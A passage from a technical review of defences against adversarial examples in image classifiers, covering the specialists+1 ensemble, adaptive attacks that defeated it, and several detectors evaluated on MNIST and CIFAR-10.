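The clean cat gets all 11 of its possible votes. If each of those members has 95% confidence in "cat", so does the system. When the vote is unanimous, the system leaves out the other ten members because they can't vote for cat. Averaging over all 21 would give cat at most 11/21, or about 0.52, even if every member that covers it agreed.

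The altered cat gets eight votes for dog, three short of the 11 needed, so the system averages the predictions of all 21 members. The eight votes contribute at most 8/21, or about 0.38, to the average confidence in dog. The three members that cover dogs but vote for horse can each have a confidence of at most one half in dog, because it isn't their first choice. They raise the maximum to 9.5/21, or about 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system rejects the image.

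The attack would have succeeded if those three members had also voted for dog. They were never trained on cats, so they can't recognise the image and have to choose among dogs, horses, a few vehicles and, for two of them, birds or frogs. A cat looks more like a dog than like most of the other options, so they might vote for dog even on a clean cat image. The attack would then fail only if at least one of the eight members that cover both classes resisted it.

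In Abbasi and Gagné's matrix, altered cats were mistaken for frogs more often than for dogs (43% compared with 7%). Three members cover both cats and frogs, and eight cover frogs but not cats. One of those eight was trained on frogs, dogs, horses and vehicles, and it might well choose dog for an altered cat, which would be enough to prevent a unanimous vote for frog. Another eight members cover cats but not frogs. They can't vote for frog, but this gives no protection, because the rule doesn't require their votes.

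The same strictness affects clean images. Suppose ten of the 11 members covering cats vote for cat with confidence 0.95, and the last votes for dog and has confidence 0.10 in cat. The system's confidence in cat falls from 0.95 to about 0.46. Any disagreement among the members that cover a class keeps the confidence in that class at or below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the system almost always gives the generalist's answer or rejects the image, and any specialist that covers the generalist's class can cause a rejection by voting for another class.

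The system therefore can't answer correctly on more clean images than the generalist alone, and it may do so on far fewer. If each of the 11 members covering an image's class were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all 11 would be right on only 57% of clean images. Real networks tend to get the same images wrong, so the share should be higher. But when members aren't accurate, the diversity that helps against attacks still reduces the number of correct answers, because a specialist can be wrong on images that the other members get right.

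### Results on transferred examples

Abbasi and Gagné tested the ensemble on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All their networks had the same small design: three convolutional layers of 32, 32 and 64 filters, followed by one fully connected layer and softmax. They trained each network for 150 passes through its data, without the flipped or shifted copies of images that developers often add.

Abbasi and Gagné made the adversarial examples on a separate network that was not part of any system they tested, so an example could fool those systems only if it transferred to them. The separate network correctly classified 9,943 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and 8,152 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They altered each correctly classified image with three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues.

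The comparison included a single network with different starting weights from the attacked one, an ensemble of five generalists with different starting weights, and the specialists+1 ensemble. Abbasi and Gagné plotted each system's confidence on the adversarial examples and on the clean images it classified correctly. They also plotted the error rates E_A and E_D against the threshold but gave no table of rates, so the results are mostly comparisons between curves.

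On MNIST, the specialists+1 ensemble had much lower confidence than the other two systems on most of the adversarial examples it misclassified. Under all three attacks, its confidence on these examples was usually below 0.5. The three systems had roughly similar confidence on clean images they classified correctly. A threshold of 0.5 therefore removed many of the specialists+1 ensemble's mistakes on adversarial examples while rejecting few clean digits.

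The error curves for the specialists+1 ensemble drop sharply around a threshold of 0.5, while those for the other two systems decline more gradually. This fits the voting rule. A unanimous vote usually gives a confidence close to 1 and a divided vote gives 0.5 or less, so few images should fall in between. (The paper says that E_A does not fall monotonically for this ensemble. Raising the threshold can't increase E_A, so this presumably refers to a curve that drops in a step and then levels off.)

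The five generalists also rejected more adversarial examples as the threshold rose, but their rejection rate peaked at a higher threshold, where they rejected clean images too.

The three attacks transferred to very different degrees. In the plots of E_A, the axis extends to 90% on both datasets for the fast gradient sign, to 50% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 for DeepFool, and to only 16% and 25% for Szegedy and colleagues' method. Other networks often classified the examples from Szegedy and colleagues' method correctly. The specialists+1 ensemble correctly classified most of those that remained above a threshold of 0.5, so raising the threshold further hardly changed E_A. The low error on this attack is therefore due in large part to how poorly the attack transfers.

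On CIFAR-10 the ensemble again had low confidence on most of the adversarial examples it misclassified, but its confidence also fell on some correctly classified clean images. At a threshold of 0.5 it rejected more of these clean images than the single network or the five generalists did. Abbasi and Gagné call the resulting increase in E_D slight. He and colleagues, who viewed the same design less favourably, left CIFAR-10 out of their own evaluation because the networks' low accuracy made their confidence low even on unaltered images.

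This problem is predictable from the accuracy of a single network. The network used to make the adversarial examples misclassified only 0.6% of the clean MNIST digits but 18.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 photographs, so a rule that requires 11 such networks to agree works much better on MNIST. Abbasi and Gagné acknowledged that a threshold above 0.5 would reject the vast majority of adversarial examples, but also more of the clean images.

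### Missing comparisons

Abbasi and Gagné emphasise that they trained the ensemble's 21 networks without adversarial examples. But they did use adversarial examples to choose the subsets, which come from a matrix of fast gradient sign mistakes on training images. The fast gradient sign was also one of the test attacks, so the DeepFool results are better evidence that the defence extends to attacks the designer didn't use. DeepFool played no part in choosing the subsets, and many of its examples transferred.

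The comparison with five generalists does not establish that the choice of subsets helped, because the specialists+1 ensemble also has four times as many networks and a much stricter voting rule. If the five generalists simply average their confidences, as ensembles usually do, three fully confident networks can give a wrong answer a confidence of 0.6 even if the other two disagree. A threshold of 0.5 accepts that answer, but it would reject an answer from the specialists+1 ensemble if even one member covering the class dissented. The five generalists would need a threshold of about 0.9 to guarantee the same unanimity, because even with four fully confident networks, the average exceeds 0.9 only if the fifth gives the answer a confidence above 0.5.

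A fairer test would apply the same unanimity rule to 11 generalists. Another would keep the specialists but choose their subsets at random, so that any difference in results would come from the fooling matrix. Abbasi and Gagné ran neither test, so their results support using disagreement to detect transferred examples but don't show how much of the benefit comes from the concentration of mistakes in a few classes, which motivated the design.

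They also didn't compare the ensemble with adversarially trained classifiers, which they left to future work. They argue for rejecting suspicious inputs partly because such classifiers are weak against unfamiliar attacks, so the comparison would have tested that argument as well as the ensemble. An adversarially trained network might have correctly classified some altered images that the ensemble could only reject.

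All the attackers in the experiments were static. They attacked one ordinary network and did not try to make the 11 members that cover a target class vote for it. An attacker with access to the ensemble could include all 11 in the search for a suitable change to the input, and He and colleagues defeated the defence this way later in 2017.

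## Attackers who know the defence, and the 2020 version of the ensemble

He and colleagues had full access to all 21 networks and knew the voting rule. To make the ensemble of specialists accept a wrong answer, they had to get all 11 members that cover the target class to vote for it.

### An attack on the whole ensemble

He et al. drew 100 MNIST test images at random, left out any that the classifier got wrong, and picked a random target class for each of the rest. They used a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack to search for a small change to each image that would make the generalist and all ten specialists covering the target class choose that class. They kept an example only if the ensemble's confidence in the wrong class exceeded 0.999708, the average for a sample of clean images. Any threshold high enough to reject such an example would also reject every clean digit with below-average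 confidence.

The paper reports success on every image, while He and colleagues give 99% in their talk slides. The average L2 change was 3.87. For comparison, they attacked a single generalist, requiring the altered images to reach at least its average confidence on clean images, 0.998951. This took an average change of 3.65, so the 20 specialists forced the attacker to change the image only about 6% more.

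An L2 change of 3.87 is equivalent to turning 15 black pixels white, or shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change this large to a black and white digit is probably visible, but so is the slightly smaller change that fooled the single network. The search took up to three minutes per image.

In an earlier preprint, He and colleagues reported a much larger difference, with an average change of 2.50, which they gave as 81.2% more than for a single network. They defined the ensemble's confidence there as the share of voting members that chose the winning class, so an example only had to make the 11 members agree, however narrowly. In the published version, they used the members' average confidence, as Abbasi and Gagné had defined it. Each example then also had to make the members confident on average, which explains why the average change rose from 2.50 to 3.87.

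The baseline seems to have changed too. An increase of 81.2% to 2.50 implies a starting point of 1.38, which is the preprint's average for untargeted attacks on an undefended MNIST network. If He and colleagues used that figure, they were comparing an attack aimed at a randomly chosen class with one that could produce any wrong class. Much of the 81% would then come from the choice of target. The published version compares two targeted attacks at similar confidence, so 6% is the better estimate. But it applies only to very confident examples, and a threshold of 0.5 would accept less confident ones.

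He and colleagues tested only MNIST, but this was the dataset on which the ensemble had worked best against static attackers.

### Members without a veto

He and colleagues don't explain why the specialists added so little, but the voting rule may be the reason. A class wins when every member that covers it votes for it, whatever the other members do. If an attacker alters an 8 to pass as a 2, a specialist trained on 8s but not on 2s may still recognise the 8, but its vote can't stop 2 from winning. Abbasi and Gagné's method deliberately creates such specialists by separating each class from its common target classes.

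The digits 2 and 8 are an extreme case. In Abbasi and Gagné's MNIST matrix, altered 8s are most often mistaken for 2s (40.8% of them). Applying their 80% rule to each of the ten rows puts 2 and 8 in opposite subsets every time, so every specialist covers exactly one of the two digits and only the generalist covers both. The table compares this pair with 8 and 0 because none of the altered 8s in the matrix was mistaken for a 0.

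| Classes that the member covers | Members, for an 8 altered to pass as a 2 | Members, for an 8 altered to pass as a 0 | Role in a win for the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and target | 1 | 4 | must vote for the target |
| Target only | 10 | 7 | must vote for the target |
| Source only | 10 | 7 | none |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | none |

Suppose the input is an 8. The generalist and the ten specialists covering 2 all vote for 2, while the ten specialists covering 8 all vote for 8. The system answers 2 with a confidence close to 1, although almost half of its members voted correctly. If the generalist alone switches to 8, then 8 gets all 11 of its possible votes and the system answers correctly. When the specialists are split this way, the generalist decides the answer, as it would without them.

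The ten members that cover 2 but not 8 can still spoil the attack by voting for some other digit, like the members in the earlier example that covered dogs but not cats. A static attacker can't control these votes, which may be why so many transferred examples divided the ensemble. An adaptive attacker includes these members in the search.

Giving the other members a veto wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reject nearly every clean image. A specialist that doesn't cover 2 has to vote for some other digit even when the image is a clean 2, and it may do so with high confidence. If it votes for 8, the system can't distinguish a correctly classified 8 from a digit the specialist doesn't cover.

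Separating the common pairs also means that fewer of the votes the attacker needs come from members trained on both the source and target classes. Under the 80% rule on the MNIST matrix, these members supply an average of 5.5 of the 11 votes when the target is a common one for that source, and 6.5 when it isn't. In an ensemble of 11 generalists, they would supply all 11. It is less clear how much this helps the attacker. A member trained on both classes has learned to tell them apart, but one trained on the target and not the source may also be hard to fool if the image looks more like another of its classes.

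### Why common target classes took smaller changes

By chance, 33 of He and colleagues' examples were aimed at one of the source class's common target classes. These examples had an average L2 change of 3.06, which implies an average of about 4.3 for the others. He and colleagues concluded that the ensemble was weaker at detecting the mistakes that Abbasi and Gagné had designed it to catch.

The missing veto might contribute to this, but a simpler explanation is that an untargeted attack tends to push an image into a nearby class. The common target classes are therefore mostly those an attacker can reach with a small change. This would also be true of a single network.

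The published averages support the simpler explanation. The ensemble includes a generalist, so fooling all 11 members should take at least as large a change as fooling a generalist alone. Across all the images, the ensemble raised the average change needed by 0.22. Even if the whole increase fell on the examples with uncommon targets, it would raise their average by only about 0.33. The gap between common and uncommon targets is about 1.2, so at least 70% of it should also exist for a single network. This assumes that the two sets of examples had similar images and targets. He and colleagues didn't report a single network's result for the same 33 images, which would have settled the question.

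### The 2020 version

Abbasi and Gagné revised the ensemble in 2020 with Arezoo Rajabi and Rakesh Bobba. Abbasi and colleagues kept the voting rule but changed how they chose the subsets. A class j now goes on the list for source class i if its fooling rate cᵢⱼ, the share of altered images of i that become j, is above the average for that row:

Uᵢ = all classes j with cᵢⱼ > μᵢ, where μᵢ = (cᵢ₁ + … + cᵢ_K) / K

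As before, the classes that aren't on the list form a second subset. (The paper calls μᵢ an average, but its formula leaves out the division by K. Without the division, no class could ever make the list.)

With ten classes, the average is 10% if the row sums to 100%. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 matrix, the new rule removes trucks from the list for cats, because only 7.4% of altered cats became trucks. The list for cars shrinks to trucks alone, because 65.4% of altered cars became trucks and no other class received more than 8.5%. A specialist trained on that list would be useless, because a network trained on a single class always gives the same answer. Abbasi and colleagues computed a new matrix, which may not have had this problem. On the 2017 MNIST matrix, three members would cover both 2 and 8 under the new rule, compared with one under the old rule.

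They also replaced the small CIFAR-10 networks with a design based on VGG, a deeper type of convolutional network. This addressed a weakness of the 2017 ensemble, whose members often misclassified even clean photographs.

### The limit on confidence when members disagree

Abbasi and colleagues proved that if no class wins the vote, the ensemble's highest confidence is below 0.5 + 1/(2M), where M is the number of members. For 21 members the limit is 0.524. The proof has three steps:

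1. If no class wins, the class with the most votes has m votes, where m is less than (M + 1)/2.
2. The system averages the confidences of all M members. Each of the m voters adds at most 1 to the sum for this class, and the proof treats the contribution of the other members as zero.
3. The confidence is therefore at most m/M, which is less than 0.5 + 1/(2M).

The second step assumes that a member has almost no confidence in any class except the one it votes for. Abbasi and colleagues justify this by saying that neural networks are poorly calibrated and tend to put nearly all their confidence in one class. But a less certain member could vote for one class with a confidence of 0.51 and have a confidence of 0.49 in another.

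The voting rule keeps the confidence at or below 0.5 even without this assumption. Of the (M + 1)/2 members that cover a losing class, at least one prefers another class and adds at most 0.5 to the sum, while the others add at most 1 each. The sum is then at most

(M + 1)/2 − 1 + 0.5 = M/2

and the average is at most 0.5. This closes a small gap in the original argument. Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, and a limit of 0.524 would allow a divided ensemble to have a confidence just above it. With a limit of 0.5, the system rejects every image on which no class wins, because it accepts only confidences above the threshold.

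A fixed threshold is convenient for the defender because, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, some other detectors need a different threshold for each dataset and type of attack. However, the limit applies only when the members disagree, so an adversarial example on which they agree gets past it.

### Whether separated specialists have to disagree

Abbasi and colleagues offer a separate argument that adversarial examples cause disagreement. Suppose an attacker uses an ordinary network to alter an image of class k, with a target class k′ that is one of k's common target classes. The rule for choosing subsets separates k from k′ at least once, so at least one specialist covers k but not k′ and can't vote for k′. They conclude that the specialists covering k can't all be fooled into choosing k′, and that the resulting disagreement will lower the ensemble's confidence.

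This specialist can't vote for k′, but k′ can win without its vote, because whether k′ wins depends only on the members that cover k′. In the example of the altered 8, ten specialists cover 8 but not 2, and 2 can win even if all ten vote against it. If the argument were correct, no adversarial example could win a unanimous vote for a common target class. He and colleagues produced 33 that did, on an ensemble that separated the classes in the same way. In discussing white-box attacks, Abbasi and colleagues correctly say that the attacker has to fool all the specialists that cover the target class.

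They give a different reason why white-box attacks should be difficult. On a clean image, the system averages only the members that cover the source class, and an attack begins by following the gradient of that average. Each of these members was trained on a different set of wrong classes, so lowering its confidence in the right class may push the image in a different direction. The combined change may spread the votes across classes instead of producing a new winner, and further steps may spread them more.

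This is plausible for an attack that only tries to lower confidence in the right class. But an attacker who chooses one target class can push every member that covers it towards the same answer, as He and colleagues had already done.

### Transferred examples in 2020

For the black-box test, Abbasi and colleagues made adversarial examples using a separate ordinary network, so the attackers were again static. They made 2,000 with the fast gradient sign method and 2,000 with its targeted version, using steps of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and 200 with the Carlini-Wagner attack at a margin κ of 40. They also used DeepFool. They again compared the ensemble with a single network and five generalists.

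The specialists used the fixed threshold of 0.5. For the other systems, Abbasi and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised E_A + E_D, where E_A is the share of adversarial examples that were misclassified and accepted, and E_D is the error on clean images. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and system | E_A, fast gradient sign | E_A, targeted version | E_A, Carlini-Wagner | E_A, DeepFool | E_D |
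|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single network | 48.21 | 28.15 | 41.5 | 88.68 | 0.84 |
| MNIST, five generalists | 24.02 | 18.35 | 28.5 | 72.73 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, specialists | 18.58 | 18.05 | 24 | 54.24 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, single network | 59.37 | 23.47 | 51.5 | 28.81 | 12.11 |
| CIFAR-10, five generalists | 36.59 | 8.37 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 13.79 or 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10, specialists | 25.66 | 4.21 | 3.5 | 6.02 | 21.25 |

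(The five generalists have two values of E_D on CIFAR-10 because the best threshold depended on the attack. The higher value goes with the fast gradient sign and DeepFool.)

On MNIST, the specialists had the lowest error in every column, including on clean images, but some of the differences from the five generalists were tiny. For the targeted fast gradient sign, the gap of 0.3 percentage points is six images out of 2,000. For Carlini-Wagner, it is nine images out of 200, which could be chance. The specialists had a clear advantage only on the untargeted fast gradient sign and on DeepFool, and they still accepted wrong labels for more than half of the DeepFool examples. DeepFool also transferred far better than in 2017, when the plotted error on MNIST stayed within 50%. Abbasi and colleagues don't explain the change or give their settings for this attack.

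On CIFAR-10, the specialists accepted the fewest adversarial examples but made the most errors on clean images, with an E_D of 21.25%, about nine percentage points higher than the single network's. The five generalists had a lower sum of E_A and E_D on three of the four attacks, and the specialists had a lower sum only on the untargeted fast gradient sign. The five generalists got some help from tuning the threshold on the test attacks, which a real defender wouldn't have in advance. But on Carlini-Wagner the specialists accepted only one fewer mistake than the generalists, seven against eight, and their E_D was more than seven percentage points higher.

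Adding the two rates also assumes that attacks are as common as clean images. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the CIFAR-10 specialists do better than the single network only when attacks make up more than 16% to 32% of all inputs, depending on the type of attack. Few systems face that many attacks. On MNIST the specialists do better at any rate of attack, because both of their error rates are lower.

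### The white-box tests

Abbasi and colleagues then attacked each system directly, with full access to its parameters. An attack succeeded if the system chose a wrong class with confidence above its threshold, which was 0.5 for the specialists and 0.9 for the other two. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| System | MNIST, fast gradient sign | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, iterative | CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, iterative |
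|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.94 | 66.16 | 66.84 | 86.16 | 81.38 | 93.93 |
| Five generalists | 71.58 | 50.64 | 48.62 | 42.65 | 13.96 | 45.78 |
| Specialists | 45.15 | 27.43 | 13.63 | 34.1 | 7.43 | 34.20 |

The specialists had the lowest rate in every column, but the attacks were weak. The fast gradient sign attack and its targeted version ran for two steps, and the iterative attack ran for ten. On MNIST, the iterative attack failed on a third of the images even against the single network, whose only defence was a confidence threshold, so its failures against the specialists are weak evidence that their defence works.

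The iterative attack's 66.84% on the single MNIST network may not be directly comparable with the fast gradient sign's 89.94%, because the two attacks may have had different budgets. The iterative attack used steps of 0.02, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.2 in ten steps. The fast gradient sign used 0.2, but the paper doesn't specify whether that was the size of each step. If it was, the attack could move a pixel by 0.4 in two steps. On CIFAR-10, where the same question arises, the iterative attack did better than the fast gradient sign against the single network, as its extra steps would suggest.

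The voting rule also hinders these attacks if, as Abbasi and colleagues' analysis describes, they follow the gradient of the ensemble's combined output. On a clean 8, that output comes only from the members that cover 8. If the attacker is aiming for 2, only those that also cover 2 can assign it any confidence. The first step is therefore calculated without the specialists that cover 2 but not 8, although 2 can't win without their votes. They are included only once the members disagree, when a two-step attack has at most one step left. He and colleagues avoided this by including every necessary member from the start.

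He and colleagues had also warned that the fast gradient sign method may fail where slower, optimisation-based methods succeed. Abbasi and colleagues cite He and colleagues' paper but didn't repeat its white-box attack on the new ensemble, so the success rates in the table are minimum estimates of what an attacker with full access could achieve. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change that worked and didn't limit how far a single pixel could move.

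### An attacker with a copy of the ensemble

Abbasi and colleagues tested one attack designed around the defence, in a grey-box setting where the attacker knows the design but not the parameters. Following He and colleagues, they built a second ensemble of 20 specialists and a generalist, used it to make targeted Carlini-Wagner examples from 100 MNIST images, and tried these on the original ensemble, which rejected 74 and accepted 26. They say some of the 26 were changed so much that even a person could misread the digit, so these shouldn't count as adversarial examples, but they don't say how many.

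The acceptance rate is close to the 24% for Carlini-Wagner examples made on an ordinary network, so knowing the design hardly helped this attacker. Two separately trained ensembles may disagree enough to stop most examples from transferring, or the attacker may not have aimed for enough confidence. The examples made on the ordinary network had a margin of 40, which makes transfer more likely, but the paper gives no margin for the grey-box attack.

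The result is encouraging for a defender who can keep the parameters secret, although an attacker with several different images could expect one in four to get through. It doesn't help a defender whose networks have leaked or are public. Nobody appears to have independently tested the 2020 version, so the best evidence of how it would do against an attacker with full access is still He and colleagues' attack on the 2017 ensemble, which used the same voting rule.

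## Detectors that look for other signs of an attack

The specialists were one of many detectors proposed in 2016 and 2017, and others failed in much the same way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. Each looked for a sign that was supposed to distinguish adversarial examples from clean images, such as unusual pixel statistics or unusual values in the network's hidden layers. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten, and on CIFAR-10 their changes to the images stayed invisible.

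Carlini and Wagner first tried a static attacker using the Carlini-Wagner attack. They then tried an adaptive attacker with full access, who included the detector in the search for adversarial examples. If only the adaptive attack worked, they also tried a grey-box attacker, who didn't know the detector's parameters. All the attacks were targeted. Carlini and Wagner judged a detector mainly by how much it increased the average L2 change the attacker needed.

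### A second network

Three of the ten detectors used a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for these examples. Zhitao Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to label images as clean or altered. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues also trained a separate network, but fed it values from the classifier's hidden layers instead of the image.

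On MNIST, the first two designs caught about 98% of the static attacker's examples. On CIFAR-10, for which their designers had made no claims, they had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of the attacker's examples. The hidden-layer design caught 99% of fast gradient sign examples on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples, and it rejected 28% of clean images.

For the adaptive attack on a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was

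(D(x) + 1) × the highest score of any ordinary class

Here D(x) is the detector's score. If it is positive, the detector rejects the image and the extra class gets the highest score. Otherwise, the combined network returns the classifier's answer. A standard targeted attack on the combined network therefore finds images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

This attack always succeeded against Gong and colleagues' detector on MNIST, and the average change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the retrained classifier with the extra class, it rose to 2.26. The hidden-layer detector increased the change on CIFAR-10 by a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still far too small to see. Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped, since examples made on a copy of the retrained classifier, trained on different images, fooled the original 98% of the time.

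### Statistics of the image

Principal component analysis describes an image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel observed that adversarial examples put more weight on the last patterns, where clean images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the digits' almost completely black border. Because of that border, the last patterns consist mostly of border pixels, and attacks leave faint grey marks there. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them.

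Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues used the same idea to restrict the attacker, by giving the classifier only the first few patterns. Fooling a simple network that used 25 patterns took almost three times as large a change to the input as fooling one that used all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool, and more accurate.

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. It failed to distinguish 100 adversarial MNIST images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images, although the attacker had not tried to evade it.

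### Statistics of the hidden layers

Hidden layers may be a better place to look, because their values have more to do with what the image shows. Reuben Feinman and colleagues compared an image's values in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the class the network had predicted. Their detector rejected the image if too few of those training images had similar values.

Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that scores how typical an input is of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored higher than the original images, so no threshold can make the detector work. On MNIST, the detector caught static attacks, and an adaptive attacker had to raise the average change to the image from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it.

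Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, argue that the last layer is a poor place to look for attacks because even a small change can make an image indistinguishable there from real members of the target class. Their detector therefore uses three layers. For each layer, they train a support vector machine, a classifier that here gives a class a lower score the further the input lies from that class's training examples. A fourth support vector machine combines these scores into a final score for each class, and the system rejects the image if the highest final score is at or below a threshold. They chose a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images.

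Sotgiu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. For an image x of class y, it looks for an altered image x′ within the budget that minimises

s_y(x′) − (the highest score of any wrong class)

where s_y is the final score of the right class. The attack leaves the reject option out of the formula, so it aims for a wrong class with a high score and not just for any result other than y. An attacker who only lowered s_y might end up with an image that resembles no class and that the system rejects.

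They ran this attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several L2 budgets. While the budget was small, raising it made the detector reject more images, because the altered images lay far from the training examples of every class. With larger budgets, the attack moved the images close to the examples of a wrong class, and the detector could no longer detect them. The three-layer system did only slightly better than an earlier one that used the last layer alone, and both did better than the undefended network.

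Some of the advantage over the undefended network comes from how Sotgiu and colleagues score rejections. Under attack, they count every rejection as a success, even if the system would have rejected the original image too. Robust accuracy with rejection would count those cases as errors. They did follow good practice by raising the perturbation budget until the defence failed. Any defence must fail once the attacker can replace the image with a different one, so a curve that stays high at huge budgets usually means that the attack isn't working properly.

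### Whether the answer survives a disturbance

A detector might also recognize an altered image by how easily its classification changes. If the attacker has only just pushed the image across the boundary between two classes, a small change to the image or the network may restore the original classification.

One of the ten detectors blurred each image before classifying it, which undid 80% of the static attacker's low-confidence examples. But averaging neighbouring pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with the blur added as a first layer. The average change they needed to make to each image did not increase.

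Feinman and colleagues disturbed the network instead, using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. They ran the network many times on each image and rejected images whose confidences varied too much. This caught 75% of the static attacker's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The detector still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, because the measure of variation was on such a different scale from the rest of the attack's formula that the search made little progress. Carlini and Wagner then dropped that measure and looked for images that many copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all assign to the target class. Warren He and colleagues beat the specialists in a similar way, by looking for images that the specialists agreed on.

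The new attack succeeded on 98% of images. It needed an average change of 3.68 on MNIST, which was becoming noticeable, and about five times the usual change on CIFAR-10, which was not noticeable. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. The failed first attempt also shows that a detector can easily pass a badly designed adaptive test.

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares the network's outputs on an image and two simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. In the other, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. For each pair of these three images, the detector adds up the differences between the network's confidences in every class. If the network gives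 99% to "bird" on the original and 99% to "aeroplane" on the smoothed copy, the sum is close to its maximum of 2. The detector rejects the image if the largest of the three sums exceeds a threshold, for example 0.3076 on MNIST.

It reached 99.74% accuracy on a half-clean, half-adversarial test set against static attackers using the fast gradient sign method and an attack that changes a few pixels. Xu and colleagues later tested a simpler version against static attackers using Carlini-Wagner attacks and reported 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

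He and colleagues then evaded the full detector on every image they tried. Reducing the colours hinders a gradient attack, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. So they followed the gradients for the original and the smoothed copy, and kept the results that still worked after the rounding. The average change was 4.76 on MNIST, compared with 1.38 for an undefended network, and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.214. People could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images. Those images had an average score of 0.168, which is less suspicious than the 0.225 average for the clean images they came from.

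(On CIFAR-10, fooling the colour reduction alone took a larger change, 0.945. An image that passes the full detector should normally fool the colour-reduced network as well, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. All these averages are upper limits on what an attacker needs.)

### A detector from 2025 that covers parts of the image

The same idea has returned in newer work. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across a CIFAR-10 image and classify the image at each position of the square. At every position they calculate the entropy of the confidences pⱼ, a measure of how spread out they are:

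−Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, summed over all classes j

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the confidence and about 3.3 when ten classes share it equally. The detector averages the entropy over all positions and rejects the image if the average is above a threshold, by default 0.1. This default is strict, because even a network that gave 98% to one class and 2% to another at every position would exceed it.

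The average entropy is roughly a measure of ordinary low confidence across the partly covered copies. Li and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the answer changes as the square moves, but it doesn't measure change. If the network answered "cat" with full confidence at half the positions and "dog" with full confidence at the others, the entropy would be 0 throughout and the detector would accept the image.

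The reported accuracy is above 62% in most cases and reaches 96.5%. The published percentages fit a test with 100 clean and 100 altered images per attack, so the two kinds of error can be calculated. The table lists them for a 7 × 7 pixel square and a classifier with 96% accuracy.

| Attack | Altered images caught, of 100 | Clean images rejected, of 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels | 97 | 5 | 96% |
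| DeepFool | 95 | 15 | 90% |
| Fast gradient sign | 93 | 22 | 85.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 75 | 23 | 76% |
| BIM, repeated fast gradient sign steps | 81 | 56 | 62.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so 62.5% is poor. In that row, the detector also rejected more than half of the clean images. The figures are optimistic too, because Li and colleagues picked the best threshold for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. With less accurate classifiers, the detector's accuracy on some attacks fell to about 51%.

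DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, so its examples lie near a boundary and are classified with low confidence. BIM and projected gradient descent keep raising the loss after that, so their examples are usually assigned to a wrong class with high confidence. The detector did much worse on these two attacks, which is expected if it mostly measures confidence.

Li and colleagues tested the detector only against ready-made attacks on the classifier, not against an attacker who adapts to the detector. An obvious adaptive attack would average the loss for the target class over all positions of the square, as Carlini and Wagner averaged it over different settings of dropout. Li and colleagues also compare the detector's 76% on projected gradient descent with about 47% for adversarially trained classifiers, but these figures measure different things. The 76% is the share of clean and altered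 images that the detector correctly identifies as clean or altered, where guessing would give 50%, while the 47% is the share of altered images that the classifiers still label correctly, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

### Joining several detectors

A defender might hope that several detectors together would miss few attacks, even if each misses some. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues combined three detectors, from Gong et al., Metzen et al. and Feinman et al., and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. They reused the combined network with the extra class, setting D(x) to the highest of the three detectors' scores, which is negative only when all three accept the image.

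The average L2 change rose from 0.11 for the undefended network to 0.18, which was still invisible. To find out why the increase was so small, they made examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two:

| Examples made to evade | Also evaded Gong's | Also evaded Metzen's | Also evaded Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector (network on the image) | 100% | 43% | 96% |
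| Metzen's detector (network on hidden layers) | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector (closeness to training images) | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to the other two, because at least 92% of the examples made against either of them also evaded it, without being designed to. This agrees with the finding that on CIFAR-10 it scores most adversarial examples as more typical than clean images. The other two detectors, both neural networks, missed many of the same examples even though one received pixels and the other hidden values. An attacker who has evaded one of these networks has often evaded the other too, and otherwise only has to adjust the image further.

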